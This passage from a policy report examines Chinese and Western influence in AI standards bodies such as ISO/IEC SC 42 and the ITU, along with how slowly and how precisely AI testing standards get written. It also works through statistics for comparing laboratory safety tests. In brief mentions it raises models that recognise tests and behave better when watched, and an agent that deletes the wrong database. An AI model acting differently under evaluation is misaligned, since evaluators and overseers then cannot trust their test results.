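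To judge whether China holds more than its share of ISO and IEC posts, the researchers compared each country's posts with its patents in force and its scientific and engineering articles. China had fewer posts than either measure would suggest, while Germany and several other European countries had more. The researchers acknowledge that state subsidies may inflate China's patent and article counts. They concluded that China's rise mostly reflects the growth of its economy and research, and that they could not yet see signs of it capturing ISO or the IEC, though this could become a risk.

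National counts can also mislead, because a multinational company can pay for experts in several countries' delegations. David Filip, the SC 42 convenor employed by Huawei in Ireland, is an example of an expert whose delegation and employer are from different countries. American companies with offices across Europe and Asia can also place employees in several delegations. ISO and IEC report participation by country, so outsiders cannot easily count the posts that each company's employees hold.

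A post does not guarantee influence over a text either, because SC 42's consensus and voting rules limit what a convenor or editor can push through. The researchers also point out that a small, well-prepared delegation can achieve more than a large one.

### Two Chinese proposals in the ITU

The clearest disputes over content took place in the ITU. In September 2019 Huawei, with support from Chinese state-owned telecoms operators and MIIT, asked the ITU's standardisation sector to begin work on "New IP", a proposed successor to the Internet Protocol, the rules computers use to address and route data. Huawei argued that future uses such as holographic calls would need guarantees of speed and reliability that the existing internet could not provide.

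Critics of New IP, the design Huawei proposed at the ITU, feared that it would give governments and network operators more control over who could communicate. They also objected to the venue, since engineers normally develop the internet's protocols in the IETF, where governments have no votes. The IETF replied that it saw no evidence that the existing protocols could not evolve to meet the needs Huawei described. Several Western governments also opposed the plan. The ITU did not adopt a Recommendation for New IP, but supporters reintroduced parts of the idea under other names.

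The second dispute began in December 2019, when the Financial Times reported on leaked ITU documents. ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition and other forms of surveillance. Human rights advocates objected that some drafts went beyond technical specifications and recommended uses for the technology. They also worried about developing countries that lack the staff to write their own standards and so adopt the ITU's as national policy.

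This time the Chinese companies had more success. ITU members have approved a series of Recommendations on visual surveillance, a field in which Chinese companies have done much of the drafting. These texts are voluntary, and their approval does not show that any police force bought different equipment because of them. But they are the best example of what the Western critics fear. A few companies with a shared interest wrote standards on a subject that most others had neglected, and those standards now carry the name of a UN agency.

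The two cases suggest that Chinese proposals succeed more easily where nobody else is competing. Membership and leadership figures fit that explanation. Exovera found that the number of Chinese members of the ITU rose from 16 in 2012 to 106 in 2022, while the number of US members rose from 114 to 118. From 2017 to 2021, 56 of the 81 topics in the ITU's standardisation sector had at least one Chinese rapporteur or associate rapporteur, the people who lead work on a topic. Countries have to compete to chair the study groups, and China held only two of the eleven chairs in that period and one in the next.

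### The evidence against undue influence

Neaher and colleagues found no Chinese dominance across the system as a whole. They recorded how many votes nine countries held in 39 standards bodies as of July 2021, and interviewed participants and other experts. The United States had at least half the votes in eleven of the bodies, and no other country had half in any. They concluded that there was "at least currently, no cause for concern" about unfair Chinese influence. The ITU was again the outlier. China supplied 28 percent of the rapporteurs in the ITU's standardisation sector, and the United States supplied 4 percent.

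The vote count is less useful for AI testing than it looks, because America's majorities are in organisations where companies, agencies or individuals vote, not in ISO, the IEC or the ITU, where each country has one vote. The study also had a partner with an interest in the subject, the American Edge Project, a coalition that promotes American innovators. The study's main recommendation was that Washington invest more in American technology.

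Neaher and colleagues also argued from the history of colour television. France adopted its own standard, SECAM, in 1967 and spent years persuading other countries, especially former colonies, to use it. Most European countries chose West Germany's PAL instead, because it was easier to edit and worked better with other equipment. Some early adopters of SECAM later switched. Neaher and colleagues concluded that a government can't make the world accept a worse standard by political effort alone.

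That protection is weaker for AI evaluation because a regulator may never notice that a testing standard leaves out an important harm. The comparison with 5G fails for the same reason.

Exovera reached a similar overall judgement on ISO and the IEC. The vast majority of the industry experts and other participants whose views it reports thought that both bodies had strong enough rules to stop any one country from exerting outsized influence, but they made an exception for the ITU's standardisation sector. Exovera said that anxiety about China's growing membership and leadership "may be overblown", but still recommended careful monitoring of subcommittees and working groups on emerging technologies, including those in JTC 1. The Sydney researchers relied partly on this study in concluding that China's effective influence had grown little, so the two reports are not independent evidence.

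Both had very little information about how the standards were written. ISO and the ITU do not publish the names of a standard's editors, authors and contributors with the final text, or a record of the votes and discussion behind it. Exovera's researchers pieced together some authorship from news reports and committee web pages, but judged the ISO data too patchy to analyse trends quantitatively. They also found no research on whether it matters more to chair a committee or to edit a draft. The reassuring findings therefore rest mainly on the judgement of participants, who know the work well but also have reasons to defend it.

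### From attendance to content

Committee members could influence how AI is tested in several ways. Exovera suggests that China's most important influence may come from early, general documents, such as terminologies, roadmaps and reference architectures, rather than from the number of its proposals. In AI evaluation, a definition of "safety" or "robustness" in one of these documents could determine what later committees think they have to measure. An editor could also base a draft on a national standard that domestic companies already meet.

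Rivalry might also affect what a standard leaves out. Delegates could drop the category of political content because they expect a fight over it, or settle for advice so general that it favours nobody because they distrust each other. The resulting text would look neutral, so critics would have to show that a more useful provision had been possible and that national rivalry, rather than ordinary technical disagreement, had kept it out.

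The disputed claim is that rivalry between China and the West changes what testing standards require, not merely who attends the meetings where experts write them. Attendance lists, subsidies and national strategies cannot settle this, because they show that governments want influence but not whether they changed the standards. To find out, researchers would have to compare successive drafts with the comments that national bodies submitted.

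## Whether consensus standards are fast and specific enough for advanced AI

A testing standard gives no country much influence if laboratories can follow it without changing what they do. Sceptics expect standards for advanced AI to be this weak. Developers release new models weeks or months apart, while committees take years to agree on a standard. The organisations that vote on it often know little about testing AI. Wording that dozens of countries can accept also tends to be general, because precise wording gives somebody a reason to object.

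Fort wants the AI safety institutes to work with SC 42, but accepts that committees typically revise a standard only every five years and that most of SC 42's members lack the institutes' deep knowledge of AI. ISO and IEC also wait for a member to propose a subject, so an urgent risk gets no standard until somebody offers to write one. The voting rules encourage general wording, because an editor who expects a quarter of the votes to go against a particular number can save the draft by taking the number out.

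SC 42 has now published or drafted enough on testing that these complaints can be checked against the texts. The complaint about speed holds up well, but the other two need more qualification.

### How long the documents took

| Document | Subject | Starting point | Latest recorded stage | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS 4213 (revision) | Classification performance | Work item, July 2024 | Draft international standard, May 2026 | Almost 23 months |
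| TS 42119-2 | Testing AI systems in general | Proposal, January 2022 | Published, November 2025 | 3 years 10 months |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Decision to ballot the proposal, April 2022 | Second draft up for a vote, February 2026 | 3 years 10 months |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Registered, April 2025 | In preparation, August 2026 | 16 months |
| TS 42119-8 | Generative text systems | Vote on the proposal closed, June 2025 | Working draft, June 2026 | 12 months |
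| ISO/IEC 23282 | Language systems | Already a work item in December 2024 | Enquiry, September 2026 | At least 21 months |

TS 42119-2 has the fullest development record. ISO/IEC's *Testing for AI Systems* (2022) dates the proposal to 7 January 2022, almost eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the specification came out, developers had moved on from chatbots to models that reason at length before answering and agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

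Voting took up little of that time. According to the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), national bodies voted on it from 9 June to 4 August 2025. It was published three months later. Almost 90 percent of the project's time had passed before voting opened. Shorter ballots would therefore save very little time, because most of the delay comes from preparing the text.

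The experts also changed their plan. In 2022 they meant to describe how testers could use AI metrics within established software-testing techniques. The scope that ISO/IEC published in 2025 doesn't mention metrics and starts from a system's risks instead. The two scope statements don't show whether the group drifted towards generality, as sceptics predict, or found a better way to organise the subject.

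The five-year revision cycle is a poor guide to the pace of revision. TS 4213, catalogued in ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), came out in October 2022, and the committee marked it for revision on 1 May 2024, less than 19 months later. ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2024) shows that its successor was a work item by July. ISO/IEC registered the draft international standard on 29 May 2026. The committee quickly saw that the text needed work, but it took two years to get a replacement to the enquiry stage, by which time the 2022 edition was more than three and a half years old.

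The language standard, ISO/IEC 23282, is moving at a similar speed. ISO/IEC's *Natural Language Processing* (2024), a set of SC 42 slides, lists it as an approved work item. The comment period on the committee draft had closed by 13 December 2025, according to ISO/IEC's *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (2025). Almost nine months later, Finland's national body invited comments on the next draft, from 6 September to 4 November 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

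The drafts on red teaming and generative text matter most for current models, and both are still at an early stage. If TS 42119-8, the draft on generative text, takes as long as TS 42119-2 did, it will come out in spring 2029. That would miss the new limit of 36 months from registration, which falls in September 2028 for this draft and in April 2028 for the one on red teaming.

### Exact formulas for classification

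TS 4213 is an exception to the complaint about general wording. It defines the exact calculations for scoring a classifier, a system that sorts items into classes, such as a filter that separates harmful messages from harmless ones. Chinese experts led its drafting, and the Bureau of Indian Standards, India's national standards body, reissued it word for word as *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023).

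Suppose a filter checks 1,000 messages, of which 50 are harmful. A confusion matrix records what it gets right and wrong:

| | Harmful message | Harmless message |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags it | 40 | 20 |
| Filter lets it through | 10 | 930 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 40 out of 60, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all the errors. Here that is 80 / (80 + 20 + 10), or 73 percent.

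The filter's accuracy, the share of all messages it sorts correctly, is 97 percent. A filter that never flagged anything would still score 95 percent, which is why TS 4213 advises against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are reasonably balanced.

Several of its rules are binding on anyone who claims to follow it. Testers have to use the same test data for every model they compare, and none of that data may overlap with the training data. They may not use the test set to tune a model, or change the test environment halfway through. They also have to account for the number and distribution of test samples in any claim about performance.

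Even so, exact formulas leave the tester some choice. In an example in an annex to TS 4213, a system sorts 4,964 items into three classes but gets only 65 of the 223 items in the smallest class right. Its F1 score is 64 percent if the tester weights the classes equally, 88 percent if they are weighted by size, and 86 percent if all the items are pooled. The specification permits all three calculations and requires the tester to report the basis for choosing one. A reader who sees only the 88 percent score could not tell how badly the system handles the smallest class, which may be the most important one in a safety test.

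The specification sets no passing score, so a regulator who wants one has to find it elsewhere. The rule on overlapping data is also hard to enforce for today's language models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text that outsiders rarely see. Even if testers promise that they haven't leaked the questions, they can't easily show that the developer never collected them.

Another annex shows how fast specifics go out of date. It lists benchmark results for image and face recognition. The best system listed for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, scores 84.4 percent. ChatGPT came out seven weeks after the specification, and most attention in AI testing moved to systems that write text. The formulas are as valid as they were in 2022, but the list of results is now mainly of historical interest.

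### The language standard is most exact on old tasks

ISO/IEC 23282 extends the same approach to systems that process language. Its stated purpose is to measure the quality of a system's results to judge its functional suitability, meaning whether the system does the job its users need. It is meant to be a full international standard, unlike the documents in the 42119 series.

DIN's draft *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems* (2026) is detailed. Its table of contents shows more than a hundred pages on automatic metrics, procedures for human judges and the evaluation of dozens of separate tasks. The metrics include BLEU, which scores a translation by counting the short word sequences it shares with human translations, and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text. The draft also contains requirements on test data and computing resources.

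The document covers some tasks in more detail than others. The German edition has about four pages on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same thing, and less than one page on writing source code. Page counts are a crude measure, but the difference makes sense because researchers agreed long ago on how to score coreference, so a committee could write the agreement down. They agree much less on how to judge a long piece of generated code, which may run correctly and still be insecure or impossible to maintain.

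SC 42 can be very precise when the science is settled, which weakens the claim that consensus itself makes standards vague. Fort calls this factor maturity, meaning whether research provides enough evidence to justify a standard, and cites a 2024 plan in which NIST sorted subjects on that basis. NIST considered shared testing practices urgent and ready for standardization, but thought methods for explaining how models work needed more research first.

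Unsettled science is only part of the explanation, because testers could fix some things today without new research, such as how to report statistical uncertainty.

### General guidance on testing and red teaming

TS 42119-2, the guide to applying existing software-testing standards to AI, comes much closer to what the sceptics describe. Its 34 pages cover the life cycle of an AI system, risks, levels of testing and ways of designing tests. The most specific parts concern data quality and AI models, including concept drift, in which the data a system receives change over time and its performance drops. Another part covers checking expert systems, the older kind of AI that follows rules collected from human specialists.

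A test manager at a bank could use this document to organise a testing department, but it would give a laboratory little help in checking whether its score for a new chatbot matched another laboratory's. TS 42119-3, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), is similarly broad. It lists formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system), simulation and evaluation, and applies to every kind of organisation that develops or uses AI.

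The draft on red teaming, TS 42119-7, is also broad by design. ISO/IEC's *Red teaming* (2025) describes "technology-agnostic guidance" for all types of AI systems. The draft is meant to define terms, help teams identify risks and ways of attack, and explain how to plan and carry out an exercise and document the findings. In August 2026, Germany's national body still listed it as an approved work item.

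A common procedure for red teaming would be useful even at this level of generality. Two teams that both record who the attackers were, what access they had and when they stopped can at least see why their results differ. But a standard that covers chatbots, medical scanners and self-driving cars can't include much detail about any one of them.

### The draft on generative text systems

Of these texts, TS 42119-8 comes closest to how laboratories and governments test chatbots. It covers systems that respond to written prompts with text, such as conversation, summaries or code. The ISO/IEC proposal, *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, gives the fullest account of the plan.

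The proposers share much of the sceptics' diagnosis. They describe current methods as fragmented and inconsistent. They note that SC 42's two existing projects, on testing and on verification, give only high-level guidance and don't explain how to assess generative text systems. They add that developers are increasingly asking for standard methods.

The new text is to cover red teaming and benchmarking together, but the proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts. This excludes poisoning the training data and model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct private training data from a model's behaviour. For metrics, the text will refer to ISO/IEC 23282 and concentrate on what that standard leaves open. This avoids duplication but makes one unfinished document depend on another.

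The proposal answers the sceptics well on expertise. It cites the testing network's joint exercises of November 2024 and February 2025, the red-teaming guide that Japan's AI safety institute released in October 2024, and two open-source testing tools, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. Whoever wrote it knew what government testers were doing. Fort criticises the national bodies, which are generalists, and the criticism may well be true of many that vote. But the experts who draft in the working groups can know far more than the organisations that appoint them.

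The dates also show how long it takes to turn such knowledge into a standard. According to ISO/IEC's German listing, the vote on the proposal ended on 10 June 2025 and the project began on 12 September. Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority proposed International standard on quality assessment* (2026) dates the proposal to 20 April 2026, when Singapore presented it at the SC 42 plenary it was hosting, but the project had begun seven months earlier. In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed it at the stage for newly registered projects, with a note that a working group had prepared a draft.

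The proposal supports the sceptics' concern about generality. It promises consistent, reproducible and comparable assessments, but describes the future text as a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that will not directly provide quantitative details, such as a minimum number of prompts. The working group may still decide to include them. If it doesn't, two laboratories could follow the specification faithfully and publish results that are not comparable.

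### Two laboratories that follow the same text

Suppose laboratory A sends 100 prompts to a chatbot and judges 2 of the answers unsafe, while laboratory B sends 2,000 prompts to another chatbot and judges 80 unsafe. They report unsafe-answer rates of 2 percent and 4 percent, so A's chatbot looks twice as safe.

Each rate is an estimate from a sample, and a different set of prompts would have given a slightly different result. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95 of every 100 repeated tests. One common version, the Wilson interval, works well for small rates. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96, its two ends are:

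(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 2,000 |
| Unsafe answers | 2 | 80 |
| Observed rate | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 95% interval | 0.6–7.0% | 3.2–5.0% |

B's interval lies entirely within A's. The chatbot that looked twice as safe could be equally safe or considerably less safe, and A's test is too small to show which. Each laboratory would need about 1,140 prompts for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 2 and 4 percent.

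A good reason not to write that number into a standard is that any fixed minimum would be larger than necessary for some tests and far too small for others. If the true rates were 0.02 and 0.04 percent, closer to what a developer would want for a severe harm, each laboratory would need about 118,000 prompts. The committee could instead require every laboratory to report an interval, or to choose a sample large enough to detect a difference named in advance. Both rules are quantitative, and neither depends on a particular model or harm.

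The proposal also leaves open choices other than the number of prompts. Laboratory A might write ordinary customer questions, while B collects tricks that have broken other chatbots. B's higher rate would then be due more to its prompts than to the chatbot. One laboratory might draw prompts at random from a large pool and the other pick them by hand, in which case the second laboratory's interval wouldn't apply to any wider set of prompts. One might also ask each question once, while the other repeats it and counts the worst answer.

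The laboratories must then decide which answers are unsafe. With thousands of answers to grade, they often use another AI model, whose own precision and recall affect the reported rate. Suppose laboratories A and B test the same chatbot with the same prompts, and 4 percent of its answers are unsafe. A's grader flags half of the unsafe answers and none of the safe ones, so A reports 2 percent. B's grader flags 80 percent of the unsafe answers but also 1 percent of the safe ones, so B reports about 4.2 percent. The whole gap comes from the graders, so adding more prompts would not close it.

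The reported rate of harm also depends on the threshold. If a grader rates harm from 1 to 5, a laboratory that counts scores of 3 and above will report a higher rate than one that counts only 4 and 5. A standard could set this threshold and still leave governments to decide which rate is acceptable.

### Dangerous capabilities, agents and models that recognise a test

Governments set up AI testing institutes largely because they worried about what the most capable models could do. SC 42's documents barely address those concerns.

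A dangerous-capability test asks, for example, whether a model can help someone attack a computer network or make a pathogen. TS 4213 is about sorting items into classes. The contents lists of TS 42119-2 and the ISO/IEC 23282 draft have no heading on dangerous capabilities, although a general clause could mention them in passing. The proposal for TS 42119-8 names false statements, toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data as risks. It also includes the "potential for misuse" among the things red teamers look for, which is the closest any of these texts comes to covering dangerous capabilities.

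A capability test also needs a different method from a safety test. Laboratories run a safety test by counting how often a model gives a bad answer, but in a capability test they try to get the model's best performance, using good tools, careful prompts and enough time. A low score may mean that the model is harmless or that the testers didn't try hard enough, and a confidence interval doesn't show which. A useful standard would have to specify how much effort is enough, which none of the published scopes covers.

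Autonomous agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps, such as by running programs, using websites or sending messages. They fit poorly into a specification on text-to-text systems because the harm may lie in an agent's actions rather than in its text. For example, an agent could delete the wrong database and then write a polite and accurate report. The draft on red teaming applies to every type of AI system, so it covers agents in principle, but its scope does not address them specifically. TS 42119-2 covers them in the same general way. Neither document has a published heading on how to build a safe environment for testing an agent, how long to let it run or how to score a task that it only partly completes.

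Some models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they would in ordinary use, which would undermine the two-laboratory comparison. If a chatbot recognises all 2,000 of B's prompts as a test, B will get a narrow interval around the wrong number, and a larger sample will narrow the interval further without correcting the error.

TS 4213 says that test data should be representative of the system's intended use, and prompts that a model can tell apart from real ones are not. It also warns about classifiers that pick up irrelevant clues. In its example, all the cat photographs are high resolution and all the dog photographs are low resolution, so a system learns to sort them by sharpness. An artificial-looking prompt could give a language model a similar clue. But the specification deals with clues that get into the data by accident, and it offers no method for detecting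 whether a model has noticed that it is being tested. None of the later documents has a heading on the problem either.

These gaps matter for cooperation between China and the West because the committee has agreed, or is close to agreeing, mostly on subjects where a mistake is least likely to threaten another country. This is partly because research on capabilities, agents and test recognition is younger. Another reason may be that no national body has asked for a standard on them, since the committee works only on what its members propose.

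### What shared terms and reporting rules can still do

Defenders of the committees can accept all this and still argue that a standard that sets no common numbers is worth having. If both laboratories define "recall" the same way and report it for their graders, a third party can correct for the difference between the graders.

Correcting for the two graders' errors removes the apparent disagreement between their results. The corrected rate is (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate). For A that is 2 / 50, or 4 percent, and for B it is (4.16 − 1) / (80 − 1), also 4 percent. Neither laboratory had to adopt a common grader or hand over its own. Each only had to check a sample of its grader's decisions against human judgement and publish the results in the same terms. The correction assumes that each grader performs about as well on the full set of answers as it did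 on the sample.

Most other differences are harder to remove by calculation. If A tested with ordinary questions and B with attacks, no formula will convert one result into the other. A reporting rule would still show readers the mismatch, and it might stop a minister or a customer from concluding that A's chatbot is twice as safe. This would be less useful than making the results comparable, but it is probably more realistic for the next few years.

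Reporting rules also suit a slow committee because they last. The list in TS 4213 covers the source, size and composition of the test data, how the testers established the right answers, how reliable those answers are, and the hardware and software used. Someone testing a 2026 model could use it with few changes. Speed and precision therefore matter less for some parts of a standard than for others. A committee that takes four years should avoid naming specific benchmarks, but it can safely tell laboratories what to disclose about the ones they choose.

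Much of this depends on whether a standard says "shall", which marks a requirement in ISO and IEC documents, or "should", which marks a recommendation. Most of the reporting list in TS 4213 is recommended, not required. A laboratory could leave out how reliable its reference answers are, or whether it ran any test of statistical significance, and still claim to have followed the specification. Changing "should" to "shall" in a few places in TS 42119-8 would make results more comparable than another ten pages of guidance would. It would also be a fair test of the sceptics' view of consensus, because the change needs only the agreement of members whose companies would have to disclose more, not a scientific breakthrough.

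### Faster routes

SC 42 has tried several ways to save time. It is writing the 42119 series as technical specifications, which skip the enquiry stage. It has also amended its glossary and its framework for machine learning to add terms for generative AI, rather than waiting to rewrite them. It has put some of its benchmarking work into a technical report, which entered the publication stage in February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics* (2026). Technical reports can't contain requirements, so this route is quickest for the material that binds laboratories least.

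NIST has tried to shorten the work that comes before a formal standards project. In 2025 it began piloting "zero drafts", preliminary texts that its staff write using public comments and then offer to standards bodies as a starting point. The first subjects included documentation of models and datasets, and methods for testing AI. In July 2025 NIST published an outline of the testing draft and asked for comments.

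Nearly all of the time spent on TS 42119-2 passed before the ballot, which suggests that the work before the ballot is where time could be saved. If SC 42 received a complete text and its members accepted it with few changes, the proposal vote and the ballot on a technical specification would take about 20 weeks. If publication took another three months, as it did for TS 42119-2, the whole process could take around eight months.

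That is a best case, and it assumes that the years of preparation go mainly into writing. If experts spend them debating what the text should require, a zero draft only lets that debate start sooner. NIST's drafting also takes time, which the official record of an SC 42 project would not include.

Another shortcut would be Fort's plan for the safety institutes of allied countries to write test methods among themselves. Fort expects resistance to the resulting standards, especially from China, which the group would exclude. Most of the institutes would also need a wider mandate and more staff.

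Both routes save time by settling more of the text before Chinese experts join the drafting. Those experts could still propose changes in SC 42, but every substantial change would use up some of the time saved. A zero draft limited to definitions and reporting rules would lose the least time this way, because it would leave the contested choices about prompts, graders and thresholds for the working group to discuss.

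## Whether Chinese leadership changes what SC 42 standards say

Chinese experts in SC 42 write first drafts as well as commenting on other people's. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) lists six published documents that they led and five more that they were leading in December 2025. One of the five, ISO/IEC TS 25568, is about the risks of generative AI, so it could influence what testers look for. Its outline includes the aim that generated content agree with "mainstream social values", the kind of phrase that worries people who see the committees as a contest for influence. But the outline also shares several phrases with a draft by NIST, the American standards laboratory.

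### China's share of the posts and projects

China has experts in all of SC 42's working groups. It convenes Working Group 2 (data) and Working Group 5 (computational approaches), and provides the secretary of Working Group 5. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) counted 106 registered Chinese experts that July. China's mirror committee recruited 23 of them in 2024.

The table compares these figures with the totals in SC 42's business plan.

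| Measure | China | Whole committee | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered experts | 106 | More than 800 | About 13% |
| Published documents led | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| Active projects led | 5 | 61 | 8% |
| Convenors of SC 42's own working groups | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Votes | 1 | 49 | 2% |

The shares are approximate because the dates differ by a few months. Except for the shares of votes and convenorships, they are not far from the 11 to 12 percent of ISO leadership posts that China held in 2023.

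Two of the five convenors are Chinese, which is a large share, but neither of their groups is in charge of testing. Joint Working Group 2 does that work, and it has two British convenors. Ireland's national body convenes Working Group 3, on trustworthiness, which is writing TS 25568. The chair of SC 42 is American, ANSI runs the secretariat, and Singapore proposed TS 42119-8, the draft on testing generative text systems. Judging by posts alone, the Western states are better placed than China to shape what the committee writes about testing.

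Nationality is only a rough guide, though, since David Filip, who convenes Working Group 3 for Ireland, works for Huawei.

### Why the Chinese regulator counts 78

SAMR, the regulator above China's national body, announced a much larger total on 24 November 2026. It said China had led 78 international AI standards, 29 of them general and 49 for particular sectors.

Most of the gap between the 78 standards and SESEC's eleven comes from the sectoral standards. *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026), a Xinhua report on the briefing, attributes them to 15 technical bodies working on subjects such as smart cities and manufacturing. *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026) gives examples, including a standard on predicting when industrial machines need maintenance and two on managing water systems. These standards cover uses of AI in industries that have their own ISO and IEC committees, and none is among the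 SC 42 projects that SESEC lists.

The 29 general standards are harder to reconcile with the eleven. Some of the 29 probably belong to other committees, because SAMR's figure covers all of ISO and the IEC and includes human–computer interaction, a subject close to that of the JTC 1 subcommittee for user interfaces. Chinese experts may also have started new projects in SC 42 during the eleven months between the two counts. The news reports don't list the standards' titles, so outsiders can't check either explanation.

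SAMR's total also includes both finished documents and work in progress. For example, a smart-city standard that Chinese experts are leading with colleagues from 16 countries has only just become an approved project. 付's figure of 78 Chinese national standards being translated into 12 languages is a separate count.

In *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*, a report for China's state broadcaster, 王 and 曹 (2026) put the number of Chinese experts in ISO and IEC work on AI at nearly 400 and report 155 registrations in SC 42. The Chinese term refers to registrations, so an expert in two working groups may be counted twice, and the rise from 106 to 155 does not necessarily mean 49 more people.

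SESEC's eleven documents are a better guide to AI evaluation than SAMR's 78, and only four of the eleven deal substantially with testing or risk: TS 4213 on classifiers, its revision, TS 8200 on controllability and TS 25568. The others cover subjects such as data quality, computing devices and ways to describe a model.

### What one vote can do

A country that leads a project still needs other members' votes to pass it. The table shows how many allies one country would need if all 49 participating members vote yes or no, and if only 35 do and the rest abstain. In both cases, no other national body votes. The figure of 35 is a guess at a modest turnout, because SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* reported that "more than 35" national bodies were at the April 2026 plenary.

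| Type of document | Allies to pass it (49 voting) | Allies to block it (49 voting) | Allies to pass it (35 voting) | Allies to block it (35 voting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International standard | 36 | 12 | 26 | 8 |
| Technical specification | 32 | 16 | 23 | 11 |
| Technical report | 24 | 24 | 17 | 17 |

A country needs far more allies to pass an international standard than to block one. If every member votes, 13 votes against are enough to block a standard, so passing one takes at least 37 votes in favor, the country's own and 36 others.

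The testing network would not have enough votes to block a standard or specification by itself if every participating member of SC 42 voted. Nine of its ten members are countries, and the tenth is the European Union, which has no vote in SC 42. If all nine are participating members and vote together, they would need four more votes to stop an international standard and eight more to stop a technical specification. If only 35 members voted, the nine could stop a standard by themselves, but not a specification. The BRICS group, with which China's mirror committee plans closer ties, has about as many members and would be in a similar position.

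China can't start a project alone either, because a proposal has to pass a separate vote and at least five members have to supply experts. So every SC 42 project led by Chinese experts began with broad support, or at least little opposition.

These rules protect members against a text that many of them dislike, but less well against a single slanted sentence in a text that most of them want. To get that sentence changed, somebody has to notice it, write a comment with a technical reason and persuade the working group. National bodies with few AI experts probably don't do this often, so the project leader who writes the first draft has more influence over the wording than the vote count shows.

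### Performance metrics and controllability

TS 4213 gives its drafters little room for politics because its formulas for scoring classifiers are the same in every country. India adopted the 2022 edition unchanged despite its tense relations with China.

Chinese experts also lead the revision, which adds regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items) and recommendation. The revision is meant to become a full international standard, so other members could block it more easily than in 2022 if they suspected a political slant.

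TS 8200, published in 2024, is about whether people can take control of an automated AI system. It covers how to observe the system's state, how to transfer control, what resources the transfer takes and how to check that it works. In SC 42's vocabulary, a system is controllable if a human or another external agent can intervene in its functioning.

A laboratory could turn this idea into a useful test by ordering an AI agent to stop halfway through a task and recording whether it does, how long it takes to stop and what state it leaves the task in. Governments in China and the West both want this information. The definition also does not specify whether the person intervening works for a company, a customer or a government, so it suits different political systems.

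### How TS 25568 became an SC 42 project

TS 25568 leaves more room for political judgement, because somebody has to decide what counts as a risk. China's national body, SAC, proposed the project. Its proposal form, *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), is dated 8 April and names Qing An of Alibaba as the project leader. By 26 June an outline was circulating in Working Group 3. It had gone through a planning group there and replaced an earlier version.

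The ballot on the proposal opened on 29 October 2024. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's ballot form of the same title (2024) now listed the committee itself as the proposer, with a contact at ANSI. Qing An was still the project leader, and the scope had not changed. The change of proposer meant that SC 42 was putting the project forward in its own name. This matters more than the ANSI contact, which probably means little because ANSI runs the secretariat.

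SAMR nevertheless counts TS 25568 among China's achievements. It called the project the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI, and said that China had written it with several other countries. 王 and 曹 don't name these countries, but the rules required at least five members to commit experts, so at least four members besides China agreed to help.

The ballot closed on 22 January 2025, and the project started on 12 February, according to DIN, Germany's national standards body. The text reached the committee draft stage on 8 May 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's national body, more than eight months later than the proposal had scheduled. The proposal set publication for 20 January 2027, but a technical specification still needs an eight-week ballot after the committee draft, so that date looks optimistic.

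The document will provide guidance on risk, not a test method. It is meant to cover the objectives a generative AI system should meet, where risks arise during the system's life and who should deal with them. The proposers compared it with 16 existing or planned documents. They found that SC 42's standards on risk management and management systems lacked detail on generative AI, and that no ISO standard identified who was responsible for its risks. They planned to refer to separate projects for most of the detail on security and privacy.

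### The risk list and its American counterpart

ISO's outline of the same title, which went to members with the ballot, sets eight objectives and explains each in a few lines. NIST's generative AI profile, a July 2024 guide for American organisations, lists twelve risks that overlap a great deal with those objectives.

| Subject | Outline of TS 25568 | NIST profile |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Easier access to information, under "catastrophic threat" | A separate risk |
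| Invented facts | Under accuracy | A separate risk, called confabulation |
| Copyright and personal data | One combined objective | Two separate risks |
| A model that acts differently without supervision | Under human autonomy | No separate risk |
| Agreement with social values | Under accuracy | No equivalent risk |
| Environmental cost | "Environment" in a heading, without details | A separate risk |

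The outline also shares wording with NIST's profile. In April 2024 NIST published a draft of the profile that named "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations" and "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content" as risks. Both phrases appear in the outline, which dates from two months later. The outline also uses NIST's term "emotional entanglement" between people and AI, and in one place it switches from "generative AI" to NIST's abbreviation, "GAI". NIST later renamed "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations", so whoever wrote the outline had probably read the American draft.

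This overlap suggests that the country leading a project is not the only one that shapes its content. American officials influenced a Chinese-led text by publishing a useful list first, even though they held no post in the project. A NIST "zero draft" on testing could work the same way.

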